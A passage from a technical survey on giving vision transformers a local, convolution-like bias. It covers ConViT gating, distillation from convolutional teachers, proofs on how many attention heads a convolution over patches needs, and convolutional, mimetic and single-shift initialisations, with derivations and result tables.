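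The distance curves combine shifts of attention towards content with changes in the width and centre of the position map, so the rising distance does not show that the heads' position maps widened. An even spread over a 14 × 14 grid has a mean distance of about 7.3 patches, so the 27% of attention that starts out on content contributes about 2 patches. If content attention remained this broad, lowering the gate to 0.3 would raise its contribution to about 5 patches, even with an unchanged position map.

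### Learning from a convolutional teacher

Locality can also reach a transformer through its training labels. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020), which introduced DeiT, trained some of its models with a teacher. In its "hard" distillation, half of the training objective is to predict the true label and half is to predict the teacher's predicted label for the same image. An extra token, which works like the class token, produces the second prediction.

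Convolutional teachers worked better than a transformer teacher. A DeiT-B teacher with 81.8% accuracy produced a student that scored 81.9%, whereas a convolutional teacher with 80.0% accuracy produced one that scored 82.7%. The teacher's accuracy cannot explain the difference, and Touvron and colleagues thought the student had probably inherited the convolutional network's inductive bias.

d'Ascoli and colleagues looked for that bias in the attention distances of DeiT-S, using a convolutional teacher with 82.9% accuracy. Distances again fell in the early epochs, but they rose less afterwards than without a teacher, so the trained network was more local. d'Ascoli and colleagues took this to mean that the teacher had passed on its locality. Since the student saw only the teacher's labels, any transfer must have been indirect. The labels may also have helped in another way. When augmentation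 crops a cat out of a picture, the true label is still "cat", but the teacher can name what remains. Better labels might change attention whatever kind of network supplies them. Measuring the attention distances of a student with a transformer teacher would separate the two explanations, but the published curves cover only the convolutional one.

If a teacher passes on a bias towards locality, it should help less when the student already has one. Distillation raised DeiT-S by 1.1 points and DeiT-B by 1.2, but ConViT-S+ by only 0.7, from 82.2% to 82.9%. In *Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers*, Hassani, Walton and colleagues (2021) found something similar in a transformer that uses convolutions to prepare its patches. The same type of teacher raised its accuracy from 80.67% to 81.34%, a smaller gain than DeiT's, and they also attributed this to the bias already in the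 model. The ConViT's smaller gain may have a simpler explanation, since its accuracy after distillation equals the teacher's and a stronger teacher might have helped it more. This explanation does not apply to Hassani and colleagues' model, which remained less accurate than its teacher.

### What the gates show

The gates show whether each ConViT head still uses its position map after training. In ConViT-S, the average gate fell in every GPSA layer and reached about zero in layers 6 to 10. In layers 1 to 5, some heads kept high gates while others shifted toward content-based attention. The Tiny model still used position up to layer 4, and the Base model up to layer 6. d'Ascoli and colleagues suggested that larger models benefit more from the convolutional start because their training data constrain them less. The pattern is consistent with this explanation, but it comes from three models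 that also differ in their number of heads and in the positions those heads initially attend to.

The fall in the gate in layers 6 to 10 is good evidence that training favoured content-based attention there. For the gate to reach 0.01, λ must drop from 1 to about −4.6. A general shrinkage of parameters towards zero could not cause this, because it would leave λ near 0 and the gate near 0.5.

A high gate means that most of a head's attention is the same for every image, apart from border effects. It does not guarantee an offset head, because the position map can be wide. In the second layer of ConViT-Ti, for example, two heads attended mainly to content and two mainly to position. One of the positional heads stayed tightly focused, but the other broadened.

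A gate near zero does not prove that a head ignores position either. The ConViT's patch vectors include absolute position information, which the content map can use just as the heads of an ordinary ViT do. When d'Ascoli and colleagues removed the absolute position vectors from a trained ConViT-Ti, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 67.1%, which shows that the model still used them. DeiT-Ti's accuracy fell much further, from 72.2% to 38.3%. A head with a closed gate could in principle still attend at a fixed shift.

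d'Ascoli and colleagues also tested how much the trained network depended on each map. They set the gates in some of ConViT-Ti's GPSA layers to 1, which removes content attention, or to 0, which removes positional attention, without further training.

| Layers changed | Accuracy without content maps | Accuracy without position maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 62.3% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 35.0% | 53.1% |
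| 10 | 1.3% | 46.8% |

Removing the position maps from three layers lowered accuracy about as much as removing the content maps, so the position maps are useful in the trained network. Across all ten layers, removing the content maps lowered accuracy far more. Still, removing the position maps from ten layers instead of five lowered accuracy by another 6.3 points, although the gates suggest that the Tiny model's later layers don't use position. Those gates may be small rather than zero, or small positional contributions may matter more once the earlier layers have lost theirs.

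### Preferred by training or left over from the start

Positional heads may survive in the early layers because fixed spatial patterns are useful there, or only because the network started with them. Researchers have described these heads in both ways. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (Xiao, Singh and colleagues, 2021) cites the ConViT as showing that early blocks "prefer to learn more local attention patterns" than later ones. Facebook AI's blog post about the ConViT, *Better computer vision models by combining Transformers and convolutional neural networks* (2021), suggests that the network uses the convolutional bias in early layers to aid training, but also describes those layers as partially maintaining their initialisation. In the ConViT paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues similarly take the model's shorter final attention distances as a sign that some information about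 the initialisation survives.

Some evidence suggests that the early layers kept using positional attention because training favoured it there. Gates in every layer started at the same value and trained for the same number of steps. Those in layers 6 to 10 closed almost completely, so 300 epochs were long enough for a gate to close when training pushed it that way. Heads within the early layers also diverged from one another, which would be odd if those layers had simply learned too slowly to change.

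This does not rule out the other explanation. A local start gives the network useful features from the first epoch, and later layers learn to rely on them. Closing an early gate would then disrupt those layers, even if a network that started differently would never have needed the positional head. The test that removed the position maps has the same weakness, because it shows that the finished network depends on them but not that training had to produce that dependence.

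The final gate values could help show whether training strengthened a head's attention to position or the attention is left over from initialization. A gate that ends well above its initial value of 0.73 has moved towards position during training, while one that ends near 0.73 may have had little pressure to change. D'Ascoli and colleagues describe the surviving gates as high but do not distinguish these cases.

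*On the Integration of Self-Attention and Convolution* (2021) also provides some support for preference. It presents ACmix, a layer that computes a convolution and an attention output side by side and adds them with two learned multipliers. Networks built from it relied on convolution in the early stages, on a mixture leaning towards convolution in the middle, and mainly on attention in the last stage. However, the multipliers measure each path's share less directly than a ConViT gate does, since a path with small outputs may need a large multiplier to contribute equally. One of the two networks was also based on Swin, which confines attention to windows, so its multipliers did not balance local against global processing.

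If early layers tend to process locally anyway, they may not need the ability to do otherwise. Xiao and colleagues replaced the step that cuts an image into patches with about five ordinary convolutions, and removed one transformer block to keep computation the same. ImageNet accuracy improved by about 1 to 2 points, and they found no sign that imposing locality at this stage limited the network, even with larger models and more data. But their convolutions come before the first attention layer and every head can still attend globally, so the result does not show what would happen if early heads had to keep fixed offsets. D'Ascoli and colleagues came closer to testing this by freezing the GPSA layers, but they froze all ten, including the five that normally stop using position during training.

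The ablation with learned gates and a random start best separates the two explanations. If its position weights came from the code's default initialisation, they began as small random numbers. Because ‖δ‖² reaches 338 on this grid, even a weight of 0.02 changes the score by almost 7, and about half the heads would have started by favouring distant patches. If early heads in this network had ended up with high gates and narrow attention around nearby shifts, that pattern could not have come from their initialisation. Wide position maps or closed gates would have suggested that the positional heads in the standard ConViT depended heavily on theirs. d'Ascoli and colleagues report this variant's accuracy, 81.4% on full ImageNet and 56.9% on a tenth of it, but they show gates only for the standard Ti, S and B models, which all began with local heads.

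## 2021: convolutions over patches and the number of heads they need

The ConViT's local initialization imitates a convolution over patches. A convolution over pixels crosses patch borders, because the left-hand neighbours of a patch's leftmost pixels are in another patch. Cordonnier and colleagues' proof does not cover this case, since it treats every position as a single pixel. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* that an attention layer that receives only patches can still perform any convolution over pixels if it has a relative position encoding and enough sufficiently wide heads.

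### Nine heads for a 3 × 3 kernel

Let P be the side of a patch in pixels. A K × K kernel reaches (K − 1)/2 pixels beyond the patch, so it involves at most ⌈(K − 1)/2P⌉ further patches in each direction, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Li and colleagues' Theorem 1 assigns one head to each patch within reach:

N_h = (2⌈(K − 1)/2P⌉ + 1)²

For K = 3 and P = 16, the fraction is 2/32, which rounds up to 1, so the layer needs (2 + 1)² = 9 heads. Nine heads are enough for every odd kernel up to 33 × 33, because a kernel of that size reaches 16 pixels from its center, which is within the adjacent patch. With P = 1, the formula gives K², the number in the 2019 proof.

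Each head copies the whole patch at its own shift. Li and colleagues set the query and key matrices to zero and add a learned number for each shift to the attention score, as the Swin Transformer does. The head's own shift gets the number M and all others get 0. With N patches in the image, the weight on the target patch is

a(target) = e^M / (e^M + N − 1)

For 196 patches, this is 0.99 at M = 10 and rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic at M = 40. The match with a convolution is exact only in the limit, as in the 2019 construction.

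The nine heads gather a block of 48 × 48 pixels centered on the query patch. Every output pixel of that patch is a weighted sum of pixels in the block, so a single output matrix can apply the kernel. The matrix contains the kernel weight for each pair of input and output pixels that the kernel connects, and zeros elsewhere. These entries are the same for every patch, so one matrix works for the whole image. This step uses only the linearity of convolution, so the method extends to strides and dilation.

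The nine heads account for very unequal shares of the convolution's connections. With a 3 × 3 kernel, each of the patch's 256 output pixels depends on nine input pixels, giving 2,304 connections for each pair of input and output channels.

| Patch that supplies the pixels | Connections |
|---|---|
| The query patch itself | 2,116 |
| Each of the 4 side neighbours | 46 |
| Each of the 4 diagonal neighbours | 1 |

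A diagonal head copies 256 pixels, but the output matrix uses only one of them. Without the four diagonal heads, the layer would miss four connections, and only the corner pixels of each patch would be wrong. Five heads can therefore closely approximate a 3 × 3 convolution, although an exact one requires nine.

The proof does not cover the edge of the image, where the patch that a head should copy may not exist. When it doesn't, all the remaining patches have the same score, so the head averages the entire image, whereas the quadratic encoding would select the nearest available patch. On a 14 × 14 grid, this averaging makes the output wrong for the 52 patches along the border. Adding a ring of zero patches around the image prevents this, much like the padding in the 2019 proof.

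### Heads wide enough to carry a patch

Theorem 1 also requires each head to be at least as wide as the patch vector, and the layer's output to have at least P² × D_out dimensions, one for each output channel at each pixel.

A ViT-Base layer has an output width of 768, which is enough for three output channels; 64 channels would require a width of 16,384. ViT-Base has 12 heads, more than the required nine, but each is 64 wide instead of 768. DeiT-Small has six heads, also 64 wide.

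Heads that attend to neighbouring patches do not need full width. For a 3 × 3 kernel, a side neighbour contributes a single line of 16 pixels, or 48 numbers in three colours, which fits into a head of width 64. But for most kernels, all 768 numbers in the query patch affect the output, and passing them on would occupy all 12 heads of ViT-Base, leaving none for the neighbours. A ViT-Base attention layer therefore cannot perform most 3 × 3 convolutions of a colour image exactly.

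Li and colleagues concluded from their theorem that ViTs do poorly on small datasets mainly because of how they generalise, not because of what they can express. The theorem does not establish this for the usual models, because their heads are too narrow for it to apply. Their training experiment supports the conclusion better.

### Why fewer heads fail

Li and colleagues also proved that some convolutions are beyond any layer with too few heads. In the pixel case, take a kernel with d input channels and one output channel, and write it as a table with K² rows, one per shift, and d columns, one per channel. If w_h(i) is the weight that head h gives to channel i, the attention layer produces the table

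W(δ, i) = Σh aₕ(δ) w_h(i)

Each head contributes a table whose rows are all multiples of the same list w_h, so the table's rank, the number of independent rows, is 1. The sum of N_h such tables has rank at most N_h. A kernel whose table has the highest possible rank, min(K², d), therefore needs at least that many heads.

For example, suppose a 3 × 3 kernel with nine input channels takes channel 1 from the upper-left neighbour, channel 2 from the pixel above, and so on, with a different channel for each of the nine shifts. Its table has a single 1 in each row and column, so its rank is 9, and eight heads cannot reproduce it.

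The proof treats the attention weights as fixed. The theorem also allows weights that depend on the image, but this dependence does not help. As all the values in an image shrink towards zero, the content scores vanish and the weights approach fixed values. The layer must match the convolution on these faint images too, which leads to the same table.

For an RGB image, d is 3, so the bound as published requires only three heads. When the kernel has several output channels, the same argument gives a higher bound of min(K², d × D_out), because each row of the table can list the weights for every pair of input and output channels. For a 3 × 3 kernel with three input and three output channels, this bound is 9.

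Li and colleagues proved that, for patches, eight heads are too few for some kernel of every size from 3 × 3 up. Each of the nine patches in the block needs its own matrix from input pixels to output pixels. Moving from one patch to the next changes the distance between an input pixel and an output pixel by the patch size P. If P is at least the kernel size K, a given pair of positions within the patches can be within the kernel's reach for only one of the nine patches, so the nine matrices have their nonzero entries in different places. If no kernel weight is zero, every matrix has at least one nonzero entry. The nine matrices are then linearly independent, and eight heads can supply at most eight such matrices. The proof relies on P ≥ K, which the theorem's statement omits, but ordinary patch and kernel sizes satisfy this condition.

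Li and colleagues took the two bounds to mean that patches are more "head-efficient": a 5 × 5 convolution can require 25 heads over pixels but only nine over patches. The comparison leaves out width, since a head that carries a 16 × 16 patch carries 256 times as many numbers as one that carries a pixel. It also concerns the hardest kernels. For some simple filters on a single channel, patches require more heads:

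| 3 × 3 filter | Heads over pixels | Heads over 16 × 16 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine pixels | 1 | 9 |
| Right neighbour minus left neighbour | 2 | 3 |
| Centre minus the average of its four side neighbours | 2 | 5 |

Over pixels, a kernel whose table has rank r needs at least r heads and at most r + 1. The upper bound holds because one head can spread its attention evenly over the kernel while each of the other r heads deviates slightly from an even spread, and the output matrices can then subtract the even part.

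With enough channels, the kernels that need the most heads are also the most common, because a table of random numbers almost always has full rank. But many of these kernels may be close to a table of lower rank. The bounds cover only exact equality, not how well eight heads could approximate a particular kernel.

### What a shortage of heads costs

Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025) later studied approximation for other tasks in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, using one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network. Their target functions extract D features from a sequence and combine them into one output. Each feature is the minimum of some function over a large set of positions. Adding the largest and smallest numbers in a list is an example with D = 2.

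With D heads, each head can specialise in one feature, and the network's size grows with the desired accuracy at a rate that does not depend on sequence length. With s heads, where s is less than D, Yu and colleagues proved that an error of ε requires a number of parameters of at least the order of (1/ε)^k, where

k = (T/4 − s − D + 1) / ((n + 1)s + 1) − 1

Here T is the sequence length and n is the width of a head. The penalty for having too few heads is enormous for long sequences, but as far as this bound shows, there may be none for a ViT. With 196 patches, nine features and eight heads of width 64, k is negative, so the bound excludes nothing. It begins to apply at about 2,150 patches.

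Yu and colleagues also showed that a single head is enough if it is wide enough to give each position its own slots. A head that attends equally to every position then passes the entire input to the feed-forward network. For a 224 × 224 colour image, this requires a width of 150,528. Li and colleagues' bounds do not conflict with this result, because they apply to an attention layer alone, without a later network to process the heads' output.

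On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues trained four-layer ViTs with 1 to 24 heads per layer and varied the sequence length by extending the images' borders. The effect of length on training accuracy changed at about ten heads, which they interpreted as the number of features in the task. Although a 3×3 convolution needs nine heads, this result is not evidence of convolution, because they did not examine what the heads attended to. They kept each head 16 dimensions wide, so networks with more heads were wider overall, and the change may partly reflect width.

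Two further results are closer in form to the rank argument. *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (2025) considers a task in which each output depends on q positions and proves that it requires at least q heads if attention scores cannot combine content with position. In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved that k heads can compute parity (whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones) for k bits but not for k + 1, whatever the layer's width or numerical precision. Neither paper deals with convolution, but both support the view that extra width in a single attention layer cannot always replace a missing head.

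### Can absolute encodings support offset heads?

Li and colleagues' construction does not work for a model that has only an absolute position encoding, such as the original ViT. The construction removes content from the attention scores by setting the query and key matrices to zero, which leaves only the separate number for each shift. The original ViT has no such numbers, and position affects its scores only through queries and keys, so zeroing the matrices would remove position too. Li and colleagues also wrote that an absolute encoding, once added to the patch vector, "cannot be separated from context-dependent information".

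This explains why the paper's construction fails, but it does not prove that offset heads are impossible. Two vectors can be recovered from their sum if they occupy separate subspaces, just as (3, 0) and (0, 5) can be read off from (3, 5). The following derivation, which is not from the paper, gives query and key matrices that favour any chosen shift. It assumes that content and position occupy separate subspaces of the patch vector, that sine-cosine pairs encode the row and column separately, and that layer normalisation, which rescales each patch vector before attention, rescales all of them equally.

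For a pair with frequency ω, a rotation by ωΔ turns the code of position p into the code of p + Δ, as in Vaswani and colleagues' encoding. Let the query matrix discard the content, rotate every row pair by ωΔ₁ and every column pair by ωΔ₂, and multiply the result by a number β. Let the key matrix discard the content and leave the position code unchanged. The score is then

s(q, k) = (β/√d) Σj [cos ωⱼ(δ₁ − Δ₁) + cos ωⱼ(δ₂ − Δ₂)]

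where δ = k − q and d is the length of the query.

The frequencies determine how sharply the score peaks at δ = Δ. On a 14 × 14 grid, a convenient choice is ωⱼ = 2πj/27 for j = 1 to 13. For any query whose target lies inside the grid, the 13 row cosines add up to 13 in the target's row and to −½ in every other row, and the column cosines behave the same way. The target's score therefore exceeds that of any other patch by at least 13.5β/√d. With queries of length 64 and β = 6, the margin is about 10, and the head puts 99.9% of its weight on the target. The lowest frequency alone would give a margin of only 0.027β/√d, so the head would need far larger weights.

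The code takes up 52 dimensions, so it fits in a head of width 64. In ViT-Base, it would leave 716 of the 768 dimensions for content, too few to preserve every detail of an arbitrary patch. A first layer with an input width of 820 would have room for both the code and the full patch. It could carry out Li and colleagues' construction with an absolute encoding if its value matrices used only the content and its heads were wide enough.

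Zheng, Li and Lucey (2024), in *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers*, obtained similar heads numerically by optimising query and key matrices until sine-cosine position vectors alone produced attention at one chosen shift. *Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers* (2024), an earlier version, specifies separate sines and cosines for the two axes, as in the derivation. When Zheng and colleagues added image content to the input, the average attention maps no longer matched the target pattern exactly, but they still had visible peaks away from the query. The peaks were blurrier in deeper layers, whose inputs differ from the position vectors used in the optimisation. A head can therefore roughly prefer one shift without separate subspaces, at least in the first layers.

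Trained ViTs learn their position vectors, which may not fit the assumptions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the pattern of similarity between these vectors depends on the training settings. Mannes and colleagues found that position was partly separable from the rest of the patch vector. Removing the main position features from a supervised ViT-Base reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying a patch's exact position from 99.7% to 22.9%. Guessing would give 0.5%, so some position information remained elsewhere. The removed features mostly represented bands rather than waves, but a query matrix that maps each band to the next could produce a shift just as well.

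Training produces offset heads in models with only absolute encodings, which is the best evidence that these encodings can support such heads. Walmer and colleagues found offset heads in all six of their models, including DINO and a supervised ViT, and Mannes and colleagues list both designs as having only absolute encodings.

### Training first with convolutions, then with attention

Li and colleagues also used their construction to transfer a trained convolution into an attention layer. They trained a six-layer transformer with K × K convolutions in place of attention. After 200 epochs, they converted each convolution into nine attention heads and trained for another 200. *Transformed CNNs* made a similar conversion from trained convolutional networks in the same year. The ConViT, by contrast, starts with the shape of a convolution but uses no weights from a trained one.

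The experiments used CIFAR-100 images, enlarged to 224 × 224 and cut into 16 × 16 patches. The baselines and the versions limited to one phase trained for 400 epochs.

| Model | Accuracy | Training time relative to ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 60.90% | 1.00 |
| DeiT-Small | 71.83% | 0.57 |
| DeiT-Base | 69.98% | 1.00 |
| Convolution only, K = 3 | 76.07% | 0.45 |
| Convolution only, K = 5 | 76.12% | 0.49 |
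| Attention only, random start | 69.83% | 1.48 |
| Convolution then attention, K = 3 | 76.72% | 0.96 |
| Convolution then attention, K = 5 | 78.74% | 0.98 |

The best two-phase model beat DeiT-Base by 8.8 points. It has half as many layers, but its heads are 768 wide instead of 64, which brings its calculated size to roughly 156 million parameters, against 86 million for DeiT-Base. Size does not explain the advantage, because the same network, randomly initialised, did no better than DeiT-Base. That network could express the convolutions its convolutional counterpart used but scored 6 points lower. This gap supports Li and colleagues' view that ViTs struggle on small datasets because they generalise poorly.

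Most of the improvement came from the convolutional phase. Switching to attention added 2.6 points for K = 5 but only 0.65 for K = 3. The two convolutional models had nearly the same accuracy and became attention networks of the same design, so the 2-point difference afterwards is hard to explain. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show how much of that difference is due to chance.

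The convolutional phase also differs from an ordinary convolutional network. A patch vector of 768 numbers has only three channels per pixel, so a 5 × 5 layer has just 225 weights, and the feed-forward networks, which process each patch as a whole, do most of the computation. CIFAR-100 images are 32 × 32, so the enlargement stretches each original pixel to 7 × 7 pixels. A 5 × 5 kernel therefore spans less than one original pixel and probably serves mainly to pass information between adjacent patches.

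Starting from convolutional weights also made training easier. Transformers usually need a warm-up, a few initial epochs in which the learning rate rises gradually. Without a warm-up, the randomly initialized network took nearly 80 epochs to reach a validation loss that it reached in 20 with one. The converted network did not need a warm-up and scored 78.90% without it.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs at least nine heads per layer and that they have no exact conversion for models with fewer. The width condition is just as restrictive, since it excludes ViT-Base despite its 12 heads.

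The paper does not report where the heads attended after the second phase, so the gain from switching to attention may have little to do with attention moving away from its initial shifts. Conversion frees the output matrix from the convolution's constraints. For K = 5, the matrix starts as many copies of 225 weights, but training can change each of its 5.3 million entries separately. The heads could have kept copying the same nine patches while the network improved through these weights alone. Freezing the attention scores during the second phase would show how much of the gain depends on changes in attention.

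## 2021 to 2026: other ways of giving attention a local start or a local bias

Li and colleagues' two-phase training needs at least nine wide heads per layer, which rules out most standard ViTs. Other researchers have looked for ways to make attention local with fewer architectural requirements. Some methods change only the starting weights, so training can remove the locality. Others add a term to the attention scores that stays in place throughout.

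A gain in accuracy from either approach can have more than one cause. Locality may help optimisation, so training reaches a good solution sooner or more reliably. It may help generalisation, so the network makes fewer errors on new images while fitting its training images equally well. Or the best finished network may have local heads, in which case the heads should still be local when training ends.

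### Converting a trained convolutional network

In *Transformed CNNs*, d'Ascoli and colleagues applied the 2019 construction to trained convolutional networks. They replaced each 3 × 3 convolution in the last stage of a ResNet with a nine-head GPSA layer. Each head corresponds to one cell of the kernel. The cell's shift becomes the head's centre of attention, the cell's trained weights W(δ) become the head's block of the output projection, and the value matrix starts as the identity. Every head has the full width of the input, so the channel limit in Theorem 1 does not apply. The nine heads share one value matrix, so each layer adds only three square matrices of weights. ResNet50-RS, a 50-layer network with an updated design and training procedure, grows from 36 to 38 million parameters. The earlier stages remain convolutional because attention on their larger grids would require too much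 computation.

The conversion is exact only in the limit of very large α and λ, where the heads might never change. d'Ascoli and colleagues started both at 1, as in the ConViT, so each head begins as a blurred version of its kernel cell. They also removed the stride from the last stage. This makes the grid twice as fine, so for most of the stage's filters a shift of one step covers half the distance it did in training. With these settings the converted network only approximates the original, although the abstract describes it as "functionally identical".

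After 50 epochs of fine-tuning, the accuracy of ResNet50-RS on ImageNet rose from 78.8% to 81.0%. Attention accounts for only part of this 2.2-point gain. The original network was trained and tested on images 160 pixels wide, and testing it at 224 pixels without further training gave 79.9%. Fine-tuning it at 224 pixels with its convolutions intact gave 80.4%. That leaves 0.6 points for attention, and the corresponding difference for five larger networks was 0.3 to 0.5 points. d'Ascoli and colleagues do not say whether the convolutional control also had the finer grid, which could improve accuracy by itself.

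They reported a larger gain on ImageNet-C, a set of test images with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage, where accuracy rose from 36.8% to 48.0%. They credited this gain to attention's ability to separate objects from their background. However, fine-tuning also introduced DeiT's heavy image augmentation, and they gave no ImageNet-C result for the convolutional control.

d'Ascoli and colleagues tracked the heads in the four GPSA layers of a 270-layer network after its conversion. They set the learning rate of the gates to 0.1, a thousand times the peak rate for the other weights, to help heads leave their convolutional arrangement. In the last three layers, most heads came to rely on content. In the first, the average gate rose from 0.73 to nearly 1, so the heads came to rely more on position. This is better evidence that training can favour positional heads than the ConViT's surviving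 gates, which could be left over from initialisation. However, the heads' average width, measured by 1/α, grew in each of the first three layers, although some heads narrowed. The head centred on the query position stayed positional in all four layers.

Another experiment varied the time of conversion in a ResNet-50 trained for 400 epochs in total.

| Epochs before conversion | Epochs after conversion | ImageNet accuracy |
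|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 79.04% |
| 300 | 100 | 79.28% |
| 200 | 200 | 80.28% |
| 100 | 300 | 80.44% |
| 0 | 400 | 79.95% |

Converting after 100 epochs gave the best result and took about 7% less time than using attention from the start. The network converted at epoch 0 presumably began with its heads at the same nine shifts but with untrained filters. If so, the 0.5-point advantage of converting later comes from having useful filters before attention begins to change, not from locality itself. This suggests that converting later helps optimisation, but the gain is small and appears to come from single runs.

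### Copying patterns from trained transformers

Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, started from the weights of transformers instead of convolutions. They looked at the attention weights of a ViT-Tiny trained on ImageNet and noticed two regularities. In many heads, the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix had large positive numbers on its diagonal. The product of the value matrix and the output projection tended to have negative numbers there. They proposed to begin training with both patterns in place:

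Wqry Wkeyᵀ ≈ 0.7 Z₁ + 0.7 I

Wval Wout ≈ 0.4 Z₂ − 0.4 I

Here I is the identity matrix, and Z₁ and Z₂ contain small random numbers. For queries and keys, these numbers are drawn separately for each head. A singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into components ordered by size, then splits each product into its two factors. A head's queries and keys are narrower than the patch vector, so the method keeps only as many of the largest components as fit. The method requires no pretrained model or additional training.

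The first formula makes attention local if the model uses sine-cosine position vectors. With the identity matrix between two patch vectors, their attention score is roughly their dot product, which includes the positional term ⟨P(q), P(k)⟩. A rotation in the query matrix sets a head's preferred shift, and the identity is a rotation by zero, so every head starts centred on the query patch. The heads are local but lack the different shifts that a convolution needs.

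The second formula makes each head subtract what it gathers. Because the layer adds its input to its output, a patch ends up, apart from the random part, with its own vector minus 0.4 times an average of its surroundings. Suppose a head averages each pixel with its two neighbours in the grey-scale row 2, 2, 2, 7, 7, 4. In a uniform area, 2 would become 1.2 and 7 would become 4.2. At the jump from 2 to 7, the third pixel becomes 0.5 and the fourth becomes 4.9, so the dark side is darker and the bright side brighter than they would be in a uniform area. Trockman and Kolter suggest that this rudimentary edge detection is a useful starting point for recognising images.

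Their ablations on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. A ViT-Tiny with only the sine-cosine vectors scored 87.4%. Adding just the query-key pattern raised this to 89.2%, while adding just the value pattern gave 87.2%. Adding both gave 91.4%. Subtracting an average therefore helps only when the average is local. With a positive diagonal instead of a negative one, accuracy was 89.7%.

In a related test, they added a convolution to ordinary attention. Accuracy was 88.1% without it, 87.5% with the convolution added to the scores before the softmax, and 89.9% with it added after the softmax, where its weights can be negative. Restricting those weights to positive values reduced accuracy to 75%. At least in this setting, the convolution helped only when some positions could get negative weight.

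The gains varied with the dataset and, on ImageNet, with the training procedure. All the results in the table are for a ViT-Tiny.

| Dataset | Usual start | Mimetic start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.1% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.9% | 67.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| ImageNet, 150 epochs, ResNet-style training | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| ImageNet, 300 epochs, DeiT training | 72.1% | 72.7% |

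The last two rows use the same images, yet the gain falls from 4.1 points to 0.6. A ViT-Small gained 0.5 points with DeiT's procedure. This suggests that the mimetic start mostly helps optimisation, since a longer and better-tuned procedure makes it nearly unnecessary. The evidence is not conclusive, because DeiT's procedure also uses heavier augmentation, which improves generalisation. Trockman and Kolter expected larger gains on smaller subsets of CIFAR-10, as a benefit for generalisation would imply, but did not find them. The ConViT's advantage over DeiT, however, grew as the data shrank. The two local starts may therefore help for different reasons, although part of the ConViT's advantage comes from its architecture.

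After training on CIFAR-10, the model with the mimetic start had early-layer attention that resembled that of a ViT trained on ImageNet, while attention in its later layers resembled that of a network with an ordinary start. After training on ImageNet, all patches in the last layers of an ordinary ViT-Tiny tend to attend to the same few places, and this pattern was less clear in the model with the mimetic start. Trockman and Kolter averaged these maps over heads and images, so the maps cannot show whether any head had learned to attend at a fixed offset of its own.

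### One random shift for each head

Zheng, Li and Lucey gave each head a shift at initialization. An impulse filter, their term for a convolution filter with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, copies the pixel at one shift, as a perfect offset head does. Most convolution filters contain negative numbers, which a softmax cannot produce, but Zheng and colleagues point out that an impulse filter has none and that softmax attention already tends to select single positions.

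*Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers* gives the first version of the method:

1. For each head, choose a random cell of a 5 × 5 kernel as its shift.
2. Write out the attention map that would attend at this shift from every position. On a 16 × 16 grid, this is a table of 256 × 256 weights.
3. Fit the head's query and key matrices to that map, using only the position vectors. This takes a few seconds.
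4. Train the whole network on images as usual.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Initialization for Vision Transformers*, replaced the third step with a direct calculation. If P is the table of position vectors, H the target map and Z random noise, they require

P Wqry Wkeyᵀ Pᵀ = aH + bZ

where a and b are constants that set the strength of the pattern and the noise. They solve for the product of the two matrices by applying the pseudo-inverse of P to both sides, and split the result with a singular value decomposition. A head of width 64 keeps at most 64 components, whereas a one-step shift on a 14 × 14 grid has 182, so the solution is approximate. The 2024 version had tried such a decomposition and found it unreliable. The learned masks in *Making Transformers Logical* avoid the problem, because they act on the attention scores directly.

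In the 2024 experiments, the network had six layers with eight heads each and used patches of 2 × 2 pixels. Each layer added the position vectors to the input for queries and keys, but not to the input for values. The table shows accuracy with augmentation when content and position had equal weight in the query and key input.

| Dataset | Random start | Mimetic start | Single-shift start |
|---|---|---|---|
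| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 86.1% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.0% | 60.7% | 66.1% |
| SVHN | 95.2% | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 46.7% | 48.9% | 50.9% |

The comparison probably understates how well mimetic initialization works, because the researchers varied only the query and key weights. They apparently left out the negative value pattern that Trockman and Kolter had found essential.

Part of the single-shift start's advantage comes from reducing the harm done by content attention. On CIFAR-10, removing content from the queries and keys raised the randomly initialised network's accuracy from 82.5% to 87.3% and narrowed its gap to the single-shift network from 5.8 points to 2.8. The single-shift network did best with only 10% content, reaching 90.5%. With so little data, the difficulty of learning to attend by content apparently outweighed the benefit.

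For the 2025 version, Zheng and colleagues report substantial gains over the usual start on six small and medium-sized datasets, including CIFAR-10, flowers, pets and food, but only comparable performance on ImageNet. The method also improved the Swin Transformer and MLP-Mixer, a network that mixes patches with learned matrices instead of attention. As with the mimetic start, the benefit largely disappears with enough data and training.

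### Why random shifts can be enough

An earlier result on convolutional networks supports choosing the shifts at random. Cazenavette and colleagues had shown that ConvMixer, a convolutional network that closely resembles a ViT, classifies nearly as well with fixed random spatial filters as with learned ones. ConvMixer first applies a separate spatial filter to each channel and then mixes the channels at each position with a learned matrix, and only the mixing step needs training.

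Zheng and colleagues explain this by redundancy among the channels. Suppose nine channels carry the same picture x, and each is shifted by a different cell δ of a 3 × 3 kernel. A mixing step with weights w computes

y(q) = Σδ w(δ) x(q + δ)

which is a convolution with w as its kernel. As in Lemma 1, but with channels in place of heads, training can therefore produce any 3 × 3 filter without changing a shift.

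If the channels are combinations of k independent pictures, each picture needs its own set of shifted copies. For D channels and an f × f kernel, this requires

D ≥ k f²

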